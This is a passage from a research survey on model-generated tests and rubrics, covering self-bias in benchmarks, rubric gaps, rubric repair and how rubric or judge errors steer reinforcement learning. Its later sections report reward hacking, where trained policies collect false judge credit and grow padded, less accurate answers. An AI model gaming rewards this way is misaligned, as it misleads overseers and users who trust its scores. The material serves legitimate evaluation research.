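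Pooling questions from several models accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, and much of its effect is dilution. When three models contribute equally, each writes a third of the questions, so dilution alone should reduce a self-bias of 0.100 to about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three models and 0.008 with seven, where dilution alone would give about 0.014.

Correcting the answer keys helped more than the other two changes, even though the share of correct labels, with o3-mini as the judge, rose only from 87.7 to 89.2 per cent. Some of the benefit may come from making the remaining mistakes less like those of the model that wrote the question. A weakness of the adjusted weights is that they reward agreement with the group. If most of the models share a preference, a test without it will get less weight.

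### When each model ranks itself first

Many tasks have no single correct answer, and another model has to judge the results. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little text online: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. The table gives the average rank of each translator, where lower is better:

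| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model favours itself. For Claude this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55. In the single-language results, the only case without self-bias was Gemini on Kurdish. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' measure, this one doesn't use a human-written test for comparison, so it shows that each model ranks better on its own test but not which test's ranking is right.

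To separate the two jobs, the researchers replaced the judging model with MetricX-QE, a scoring program unrelated to the three models. They also had the models judge translations of texts that people had written:

| What the model does | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges the translations only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

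Each model gained an advantage just by writing the texts, and a larger one when it also did the judging. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The results support this best for Claude. Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves slightly more when they only judged, using human-written texts, than when they did both jobs, although the different texts make these results hard to compare. The study adds the advantage from writing the test to what is known about judges that favour their own answers.

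Part of that advantage may come from writing the answer along with the question. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation together with its text. When the researchers dropped this requirement, the texts became harder to translate. On Bemba, the average error score of the translations rose from 2.73 to 8.49 for Gemini's texts, but only from 3.89 to 4.07 for Claude's. Xu and colleagues infer that a model which has to supply a translation avoids texts it can't translate well. Gemini's large change may also have another cause, since 22 per cent of the texts it wrote without references repeated the same phrases over and over. Leaving out the reference did not remove self-bias, which on Bemba went from −0.59 to −0.52 for Gemini and from −0.62 to −0.76 for Claude.

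Questions can also be worse when the model writes them without answers. In the study that split web pages into chunks, the model first wrote only questions, and about 40 per cent of them were unanswerable or missed the point of the passage. The researchers then had it write an answer with each question.

Xu and colleagues think the main problem is that each model's texts lack variety. In Bemba and Aymara, a model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. The researchers selected the 50 most varied and 50 least varied of each model's 200 texts and scored the translations with MetricX-QE. Self-bias was −0.24 on Gemini's least varied texts and −0.17 on its most varied ones. For Claude, it went from −0.21 to slightly above zero. When the models also judged the translations, using the more varied texts made no clear difference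 for GPT-4.1.

The bias was mostly weaker in languages that the models know well. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, all self-bias scores stayed between −0.15 and 0.15. On open-ended chat questions that the models wrote and judged, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English and Korean, but GPT-4.1 scored about −0.21 in both languages, nearly the same as its −0.22 in Bemba. Using English questions therefore doesn't guarantee a fair test. The three models agreed on the order of three weaker open models, which suggests that self-bias matters most when the competitors are close in ability.

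### What source documents should change

Neither self-bias study drew its questions from documents, so their results apply to document-based pipelines only by inference. Wrong labels, the largest cause of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' data, should matter less in these pipelines. Their models had to solve each problem to write the answer key, whereas a synthesiser with a document can usually find the answer in the text. If the document is wrong, the false label will help any model that has learned the same error, not just the synthesiser.

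The synthesiser may still write a wrong answer from memory, then give the same wrong answer when it takes the test. In the study by Alimaskina and colleagues, 1 to 13 per cent of the prompts had no reliable support in the text, depending on the model and the source. Not all of these would lead to wrong answers, but they show that a model given a document doesn't always use it.

Style is less likely to change, because the synthesiser still produces the wording. Xu and colleagues' experiment without reference translations supports this, since self-bias persisted even though there was no answer key that could be wrong. A document may still shift the wording away from the model's habits. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) reports on a course in which an instructor used ChatGPT to write alternatives to 24 questions. The ChatGPT questions were more similar to the textbook than the instructor's own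 were (0.21 against 0.14). This is one course, and the instructor often rejected several attempts before accepting a question.

The effect on topic is harder to predict. Documents limit what the questions can be about, but the synthesiser still chooses the passages, and it could choose the facts it already recalls best. The easier texts in the translation study suggest that having to supply an answer can encourage this. The tendency should be weaker when the synthesiser has a document, because it can then write an answer it could not have given from memory. Choosing the passages in advance would reduce it further.

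If using source documents eliminated wrong labels but left the effects of topic and style unchanged, those two effects would add up to about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. On a test where the reference models average 70 per cent, the advantage would be about three points in mathematics and one in language understanding. A gap of that size would hardly affect a comparison between a strong and a weak model, but it could reverse the order of two nearly equal ones.

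## What model-written rubrics ask for and leave out

A model-written rubric can include unimportant criteria and omit important ones. One way to measure the effect is to have a judge compare the same answers twice, once with a model's rubric and once with a human-written one. The *rubric gap* is how much less accurate the judge is with the model's rubric.

*RubricBench*, from March 2026, makes this comparison on 1,147 pairs of answers from three existing collections in which people had marked the better answer. The questions cover chat, code, science, instructions and safety. For each question, two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six criteria.

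### The gap across seven models

Each model judged the pairs three times: without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the question, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the answer that people preferred:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Rubric gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
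| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. When the models wrote a rubric first, DeepSeek's score rose by 19 points, but five of the seven models gained less than 5. Human-written rubrics raised every model's score by another 22 to 28 points.

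The model-written rubrics also misled people. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92 per cent of the time with human rubrics, but only 61 per cent with rubrics from a Gemini model. A Gemini judge's accuracy on the same pairs fell from 83 to 54 per cent. Better judges would therefore help only a little. Even with a human rubric, one judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its explanation.

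The gap depends heavily on the kind of task. Here are two of the judges, both using a rubric-writing prompt called OpenRubric:

| Task | Gemini-3-Flash, own rubric | Gemini-3-Flash, human rubric | DeepSeek-v3.2, own rubric | DeepSeek-v3.2, human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 74.2 | 85.5 | 62.9 | 71.0 |
| Science and mathematics | 65.2 | 84.4 | 55.6 | 89.2 |
| Code | 59.0 | 88.2 | 58.7 | 92.6 |
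| Chat | 54.4 | 82.1 | 61.3 | 79.7 |
| Safety | 25.3 | 91.3 | 31.3 | 95.0 |

The gap is only 8 to 11 points on instructions, where the user has often spelled out what the answer must do, but about 65 points on safety. In one safety example, a user asked for a lurid description of a real celebrity's body. The human-written rubric required a refusal, but the model's rubric listed the details the user wanted, so a refusal failed. However, safety makes up only 7 per cent of the pairs and accounts for less than 5 of the 27 points in Gemini's overall gap.

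### Missing criteria and surplus criteria

*RubricBench* compared the criteria in rubrics from five methods with human criteria, using a Qwen model to find matches. Two criteria matched only if they would pass and fail essentially the same answers.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Human criteria it found | Its criteria with no human match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
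| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval found more of the human criteria than any other method, possibly because it starts from general criteria that people wrote. All five methods produced more criteria without a human match than with one. An OpenRubric rubric has about 4 criteria that match a human one and 11 that don't. If all the criteria count equally, an answer can fail every one the annotators cared about and still win because it meets more of the others.

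Some of the surplus criteria are strict about things the user didn't ask for. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 732 model-written and 574 human criteria for how rigid each was and how necessary it was to the user's request. It rated 13.7 per cent of the model-written criteria as rigid but unnecessary, against 8.4 per cent of the human ones. In one example, a user asked for a Java program to translate every possible database query from one query language to another, which is unrealistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit this and to define which queries it would support. The model's rubric required a specific software library and a specific design pattern the user had never mentioned. Under that rubric, an answer that was honest about the limits lost.

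Generating more rubrics did not improve accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 48.0 per cent with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8 per cent with 32, and with Gemini-3-Flash it stayed around 57 per cent. Having the model revise its rubric also made little difference. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 per cent with two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3 per cent with up to eight.

### The savings question

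One user in *RubricBench* asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The question doesn't include the interest rate or how often it compounds. A single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3 per cent a year, and to about 519,000 at 5 per cent. The user might also have meant a loan, or a deposit every year.

The human rubric requires an answer to identify that information is missing, avoid a specific calculation based on guesses, and ask the user for the missing figures. The model's rubric checks whether the arithmetic is right given whatever the answer assumes. An answer that asked for the missing rate failed the model's rubric because it contained no number, while one that assumed a rate of 3 per cent and calculated the savings passed. A policy trained on the model's rubric would therefore learn to invent the rate.

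A strict judge could use the human rubric's second criterion to fail a helpful adviser who gives results for two or three rates, labels them as examples and asks which applies. But the model's rubric has a more basic fault. It is written as if the question could be answered, so it would favour the wrong answer even if every criterion in it were correct.

A synthesiser working from documents would seldom write a question like this on purpose, because it starts from a passage that contains the answer, but it can write one by accident. The question from the invented mill page about which alloy the volunteers used in the clock is also missing information, because it doesn't identify the volunteers. The synthesiser's source passage gives the answer as Invar, so its rubric would reward a lucky guess and give nothing to a policy that asked which volunteers the user meant. A dataset built this way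 would also contain few questions for which asking is the right response, so the policy would get little practice at it.

### Limits of the comparison

The gap is large partly because of how the developers chose the pairs. They kept a pair only if the question was complicated, the worse answer looked better, or the reasoning contained errors that the final answer might hide. An answer could look better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. This is why some judges without a rubric did worse than guessing. The gap would probably be smaller on a more ordinary selection of pairs. Yang and colleagues tested rubrics that a small Gemini model wrote directly from the question on nine other sets of pairs. These rubrics led to the right choice 70 per cent of the time, although the judge was also different.

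*RubricBench* misleadingly calls any criterion with no human match "hallucinated", even if it is true and useful. A criterion requiring the savings answer to explain compound interest would count as hallucinated. So would a broader version of a human criterion, because matching criteria must have the same scope. The matching model agreed with human experts on 79 per cent of 200 sampled criteria, so some of its matching decisions are also wrong. The accuracy figures don't depend on the matching, so they are better evidence that the rubrics are flawed.

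The third limit matters most for document-based pipelines, because the models in this comparison wrote their rubrics from the question alone. A document could supply facts that the model lacks, but it would help less with the savings question, where the model needed to detect that a fact was missing.

### Does outside knowledge close the gap?

Dhole and Agichtein tested one way of giving the rubric writer more to work with. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), a program searches for medical questions similar to the new one and shows the writer the rubrics that doctors wrote for them. The source of knowledge is therefore other rubrics, not textbooks or papers. The writer was Qwen3-14B, and the test used 300 questions from HealthBench. For each question, a judge scored one human-written answer with the doctors' rubric and again with the model's. The table gives the correlation between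 the two sets of scores:

| How the model learned to write rubrics | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.331 |
| Instructions only | 0.426 |
| Fine-tuning on doctors' rubrics | 0.457 |
| Doctors' rubrics for random questions | 0.466 |
| Doctors' rubrics for similar questions | 0.495 |
| The same, without writing out its reasoning first | 0.545 |

Similar questions improved the result by only 0.03 over random ones when the model reasoned first in both cases. With 300 questions, that difference could easily be chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is larger, but it isn't a fair measure of how much similar questions helped. Turning off the reasoning added more than choosing similar questions did.

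Examples may help partly by teaching the model how scoring works. Dhole and Agichtein print a rubric that the model wrote from instructions alone, for a woman in labour at a rural clinic without a surgery unit. Five criteria, such as recommending a transfer to a hospital, add up to 17 points. Five others have negative weights that also total 17, but the model worded them as virtues. One takes away 5 points if the answer "avoids suggesting any home management of complications". If the judge reads the wording literally, a perfect answer meets all ten criteria and scores zero. An otherwise perfect answer that played down the urgency would score 4 points more.

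The same mistake in other rubrics would explain why the doctors' answers averaged −0.035 under the rubrics written from instructions, compared with 0.366 under the doctors' own rubrics. In the rubric written with similar examples, only one of the five negative criteria has this mistake.

A second test compares how rubrics rank several answers to the same question. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from eight models to 700 questions in medicine, finance, law and research, all with expert rubrics. When GPT-5.2 wrote rubrics from the question alone, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.434 with the experts' rankings. The figure was 0.406 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's rubrics and 0.275 for DeepSeek-V3.2's. Among the three best answers to each question, the correlation for GPT-5.2's rubrics fell to 0.171. Good answers are close in quality, so chance affects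 their ranking more, but training a strong model depends on telling them apart.

Tkachenko and colleagues ran a similar test and came closest to measuring what extra material contributes. They took a rubric writer that another team had trained and used it twice, with the question alone and with additional context. The context always included sample answers from models, and for two tests it also included something an expert had written:

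| Test | Expert material | Question only | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance and law) | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.226 | 0.353 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | An example answer | 0.172 | 0.279 |
| ACE (consumer advice) | None | 0.225 | 0.301 |
| ProfBench (finance, consulting and physics) | None | 0.361 | 0.267 |

Correlations with expert rubrics rose by more than 0.1 where expert material was available. They fell on ProfBench, but that test has only 28 questions. With the same context, the full Rubricon pipeline averaged 0.428 across the four tests.

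More knowledge therefore helps but leaves a large gap. The size of the gap is hard to judge because none of these studies measured how well two experts' rubrics would agree. A correlation of 1 is not a realistic target, since the experts' rubrics also have faults. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped the chemistry questions from ProfBench because the criteria were too vague or inconsistent, and found that the doctors' example answers in HealthBench scored poorly on the doctors' own rubrics.

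Extra material can also make a rubric worse. In another experiment, Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare answers with an expert's answer and turn the differences into criteria. The new criteria required the expert's particular choices, which would penalise other correct answers. Writing criteria from a source document carries the same risk, as in the orchard example's criterion about 3 millimetres of water an hour.

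### Merging rubrics from several models

If each model forgets different things, a combined rubric should be more complete. *RubricHub* contains about 110,000 questions with rubrics made this way. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each write criteria after reading the question, a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. A model then merges the lists, removing repetition and resolving conflicts. In a last step, a model studies two of the best answers and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. The developers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on rubrics from each stage and tested it on medical questions:

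| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, question only | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Adding a reference answer and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Adding criteria from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Adding criteria from the best answers | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Using several models added 1.2 points on one test and 1.5 on the other, less than the previous step added. Gains this small are uncertain without error ranges, which aren't reported. It's also unclear whether the benefit came from having different models or just from having more criteria, because *RubricHub* has no version with several drafts from one model. Tkachenko and colleagues combined five drafts from a single model, which gave about 103 criteria instead of 21 and raised the average correlation with expert rubrics from 0.364 to 0.402. This conflicts with the finding in *RubricBench* that more samples don't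 help, perhaps because ranking eight answers needs wider coverage than choosing between two.

The pipeline takes new criteria from the best answers, but it uses the earlier rubrics to decide which answers are best. Whatever those rubrics overvalue is therefore likely to appear in the chosen answers and then in the new criteria.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, used a simpler method, in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash each listed the points an answer should cover and GPT-OSS-120B merged the lists. Half of the 4,000 training questions came with a source document. In a pilot with 75 questions, the merged lists covered the content of answers from a range of other models. But this test can't reveal a point that all the models leave out, and the study doesn't compare the merged lists with lists from a single model.

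The merging rule may also increase the number of unnecessary criteria. The merged list marks a point as required if either model did, so one model's odd requirement applies to every answer. The scoring formula gives an answer up to 0.8 for the required points and gives credit for optional points only if the answer covers all the required ones. Suppose one of ten required points is unnecessary. An answer that covers only the other nine scores 0.8 × 9/10 = 0.72, however many optional points it covers.

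The lists also contain no checks for false statements. The prompt doesn't include them, so a second writer using the same prompt would leave them out too. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and rewarded it only for covering the points, the average number of factual sentences per answer rose from 16 to 36. The share of answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentences fell from 21.4 to 9.7 per cent. When they added a separate reward for supported claims and a small one for overall quality, that share rose to 27.3 per cent and coverage still improved.

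Merging rubrics from several models dilutes what the models don't share, as Silencer's pooling of question writers does for tests, but it doesn't fill in omissions they all share. Suppose a set of questions calls for 100 important criteria and each of three models misses 40. If the misses are independent, all three models will miss about 6 of the same criteria. If 30 of each model's 40 misses are the same for all three, the merged rubrics will still lack at least 30. The seven models in *RubricBench* have gaps of similar size, which would fit the second case but doesn't prove it, because models can miss the same number of criteria without missing the same ones.

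### Training models to write better rubrics

Expert rubrics are expensive, but there are large collections of answer pairs in which people have marked the better one. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) uses such preferences to improve rubric-based judging. Its training data pairs a helpful rubric with a misleading one for each example. With Tulu3-8B-SFT, a small model, judging accuracy averaged 58.3 per cent, 3.3 points higher than with a judge that reasons without rubrics. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 78.5 per cent, the same as when a judge used rubrics from a model four times larger.

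Rubrics based on preferences can only reflect differences between the two answers. If both answers to the savings question had assumed a rate, people might have preferred the one with the clearer calculation, and the data would give no reason to include asking for the rate in the rubric. If annotators like long or confident answers, the rubrics would favor those too.

Results for other rubric writers trained on preferences suggest that this is a limitation. Chen and colleagues tested four such systems, though not *C2*. Rubrics from one of them, RubricRM-8B, which was trained from Qwen3-8B, had a correlation of 0.261 with the expert rankings, compared with 0.206 for Qwen3-8B itself and 0.434 for GPT-5.2. All four systems wrote much shorter rubrics than GPT-5.2, and a few criteria may be enough to choose between two answers but too few to rank eight.

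Chen and colleagues train a model on the agreement among its own rubrics instead of on human preferences. For each question, the model writes eight rubrics. Another model then writes one answer to fit each rubric, and every answer is scored on all eight rubrics. A rubric gets a high reward if the answer written for it also scores well on the others. A narrow rubric should lead to a narrow answer, which will score poorly on the other rubrics. Smaller rewards favour criteria that distinguish between the answers and don't repeat one another.

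This training raised the 8-billion-parameter version's correlation with expert rankings from 0.324 to 0.452, and most of the gain came from the agreement reward. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 0.457, slightly above GPT-5.2. Its correlation was 0.645 on research questions but only 0.320 in medicine.

The method can't correct an omission that occurs in all eight rubrics. If they all check the arithmetic in the savings question and none mentions the missing rate, the answer that invents a rate gets full marks from all eight. Such shared omissions are more likely because, before the agreement training, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 207,000 example rubrics, most of which GPT-5.1, Gemini and other models wrote for *RubricHub*. A smaller model trained on those rubrics will probably leave out whatever the larger models consistently omit.

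### Attacking a rubric before using it

Yang and colleagues look for omissions in a rubric by having a model write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model call confirms that the defect is real and harmful. Another call then revises the rubric. The pipeline keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still in place. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no change. In their simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, and the revised one also checks the continent.

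Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics led to the right choice 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 for rubrics written directly and 74.0 for the best rival method. The attacks seem to matter, since the figure fell to 71.7 per cent when the pipeline looked for weaknesses without writing answers, and to 72.8 when it wrote answers without trying to cheat. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

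The gains were 12 to 13 points on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions from one test suite, but only 4 points on chat and 2 on safety from another. Safety had less room to improve because it started at 90 per cent. The gains may also have differed because several rounds of attack and repair give the model more chances to work out the right answer and write it into the criteria, which would help most on questions with one right answer.

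The same Gemini model attacks, confirms defects, repairs and reviews, so a defect it doesn't detect will survive all seven rounds. For example, it will never report the invented 3 per cent rate if it treats that rate as a reasonable assumption. Using different models for the attack and the confirmation would help, provided they don't both miss the same defects.

Rubrics can also keep changing while the policy trains. Chen and colleagues describe EvoRubrics, a 2026 method by Ding and colleagues, as developing the rubrics and the policy together. In principle, new criteria can then address faults that appear only during training. But if the policy never asks for missing information, its answers give the rubric writer no reason to compare asking with guessing. Changing the rubrics also makes scores from different stages of training harder to compare.

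Attacks of this kind search for bad answers that score too high, not good answers that score too low, so they can leave surplus criteria in place. The criterion that requires a particular Java library would remain, because it gives no bad answer an advantage.

Tkachenko and colleagues remove criteria that a weaker model meets more often than a stronger one, as well as criteria that an evasive answer could meet. In one example, a friend has eaten peanuts, his throat is swelling and he can't breathe properly. One criterion in the draft rubric was that the answer should not claim he can safely stay at home, but an answer that gives no advice also meets this criterion. Removing several such criteria raised the correlation with the doctors' ranking for that question from 0.420 to 0.925. This is a single question with eight answers, and the average gain from removing criteria in the first round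 was much smaller, from 0.395 to 0.408.

Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one assumes that the stronger model behaves better. If the stronger model confidently assumes an interest rate and the weaker model asks for one, the pipeline will delete the criterion that rewards asking. A person could catch this by writing a good answer, grading it with the rubric and looking at every criterion it fails.

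## How a biased rubric changes the trained model

Group-relative training uses only the differences in score between answers to the same question, so a rubric error changes the policy only if it affects those answers' scores differently. A trivial error can therefore influence nearly every answer the trained model gives, while a serious one can have no effect on the policy.

### Which errors survive the comparison

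*CompoWorld* (2026), which is about training agents, breaks the advantage down by criterion. Apart from constants that are the same for the whole group, each criterion contributes

weight × (verdict on this answer − share of the group's answers that pass)

In the nosebleed example, half of the four answers met each criterion, so Answer A gained 6 × (1 − 0.5) = 3 for pinching the nose, 1 for leaning forward, 1 for getting help, and −4 × (0 − 0.5) = 2 for not advising the person to tilt their head back. The total is 7, the difference between its reward of 10 and the mean of 3.

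An amount added to every answer's reward cancels when advantages are calculated, so a criterion that all the answers pass, or all fail, contributes nothing. A rubric could offer 50 points for something absurd, and the policy would learn nothing from it as long as no answer met the criterion. But once an answer meets it, perhaps by accident, the criterion affects training. If one answer in eight meets it and the eight are otherwise equal, that answer gets an advantage of 2.6 and the others get −0.4.

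A missing criterion has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the reward. Training can still make the policy worse at the behavior that criterion would have measured if the other criteria reward responses without it, as with the savings question, where the rubric rewarded a calculation but gave no credit for asking about the interest rate.

The most persistent errors come from criteria that track a general feature of answers, such as length or style. Sampled answers nearly always differ in length, so a criterion that long answers tend to meet can favor the longer ones on question after question, even if it doesn't mention length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Within a question, the longer answer usually covered more of the rubric. A general preference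 for long answers doesn't explain the result, because a model that wrote about 520 characters per answer scored no better overall than one that wrote about 230. Group-relative training also compares one model's answers to the same question, so it can teach the policy to write more even if the judge has no preference for length.

### When a small bias decides

Suppose a group has two answers, with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −0.3/0.3 = −1 and 0.3/0.3 = +1. If the rewards are 0.49 and 0.51, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. The policy therefore learns as much from a gap of 0.02 as from a gap of 0.6.

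The effect of a small bias therefore depends on how much the answers' scores differ for other reasons. Suppose a judge adds 0.02 to the score of every long answer. The first group below has two good answers and two poor ones, and the second has four good answers.

| Answer | Reward in mixed group | Advantage | Reward in equal group | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.82 | +1.03 | 0.82 | +1 |
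| Short | 0.80 | +0.97 | 0.80 | −1 |
| Long | 0.22 | −0.97 | 0.82 | +1 |
| Short | 0.20 | −1.03 | 0.80 | −1 |

In the mixed group, the bias changes the advantages by less than 0.1, and the policy mostly learns to write good answers. In the equal group, it learns only to write long answers. Random errors of the same size would largely cancel over many questions, but a consistent preference for length accumulates.

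Right-or-wrong rewards limit this problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with such rewards the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. For eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the verdicts split evenly and 0.33 when one differs from the rest, so a single differing verdict has less effect than an even split. Rubric scores can differ by much smaller amounts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a worst case from product recommendation, where the reward was the share of 40 people who had named an item. A suggestion that one person had named could earn the same advantage as one that all 40 had named. One of the models still trained well with these rewards.

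Without the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantages for 0.49 and 0.51 would be −0.01 and +0.01. The bias would still push in the same direction, but these advantages would be one thirtieth the size of those for 0.2 and 0.8. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division when rewards are noisy and close together.

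In rubric training, the answers being compared often get similar rewards. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, examined 32,653 groups of eight answers. In 24.5 per cent of the groups, all eight answers got the same reward, and in nearly all of these ties every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The average standard deviation within groups fell from 0.073 to 0.064 during training. When rewards are close but not tied, a small bias can decide which answers score higher. Near-ties should become more common as a policy comes to meet most of a rubric, so small biases probably matter most late in training. The judge in this study was a Qwen model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and a better one might distinguish between more of the answers.

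### When the judge gives false credit

A sound rubric can produce misleading scores if the judge credits an answer for things it doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to include a question about where the patient lives. One answer said only that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gave it full credit for asking.

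One test of how much verdicts depend on content used 1,000 answers that a judge had credited. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met the criterion and left the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general remarks, the two judges still gave credit 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of the time, respectively. Removing the required content therefore changed surprisingly few verdicts, particularly GPT-4o-mini's.

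A judge that credits every answer in a group in effect removes the criterion, but one that wrongly credits only some answers can make training reinforce an answer it should discourage. In the nosebleed example, suppose the judge wrongly gives the 2 points for leaning forward to answer C, which tells people to tilt the head back. C now scores 4 instead of 2, the mean rises to 3.5, and C's advantage goes from −0.2 to +0.1, so training reinforces C.

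In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how such errors develop during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* and were written by models, mostly without source documents. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

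GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three outside models rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stays between 15% and 21% | Stays between 19% and 28% |

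With the weaker judge, most of the new credit was eventually false. In medicine, the false share also rose by about 25 points when the policy was a larger model, with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, followed the same pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still at 31.6 at step 450.

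In 36 per cent of the 53,447 false credits, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge treated something unstated as stated, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or an answer that was merely on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that writing criteria with a single, explicit requirement would help with either judge.

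The three outside models are also fallible. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, scoring agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect. The three models scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the models checking it did, so some of its supposed errors may be the checkers' own. But the checkers' errors would not explain why the share of rejected credits kept rising with GPT-4o-mini.

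### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A judge can apply every criterion perfectly and still reward the wrong answer if the rubric omits something important. To look for this second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the stronger judge and compared its answers with those of the same model before rubric training. With the rubrics, the three outside models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

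| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy learned to include more, and its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics favoured this because criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria about the absence of faults, such as false statements, carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

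Longer answers also contained more false claims. For a given question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was hardly any higher. The policy may therefore not have become less accurate per sentence, but it wrote more sentences, and the rubrics deducted few points for the errors in them.

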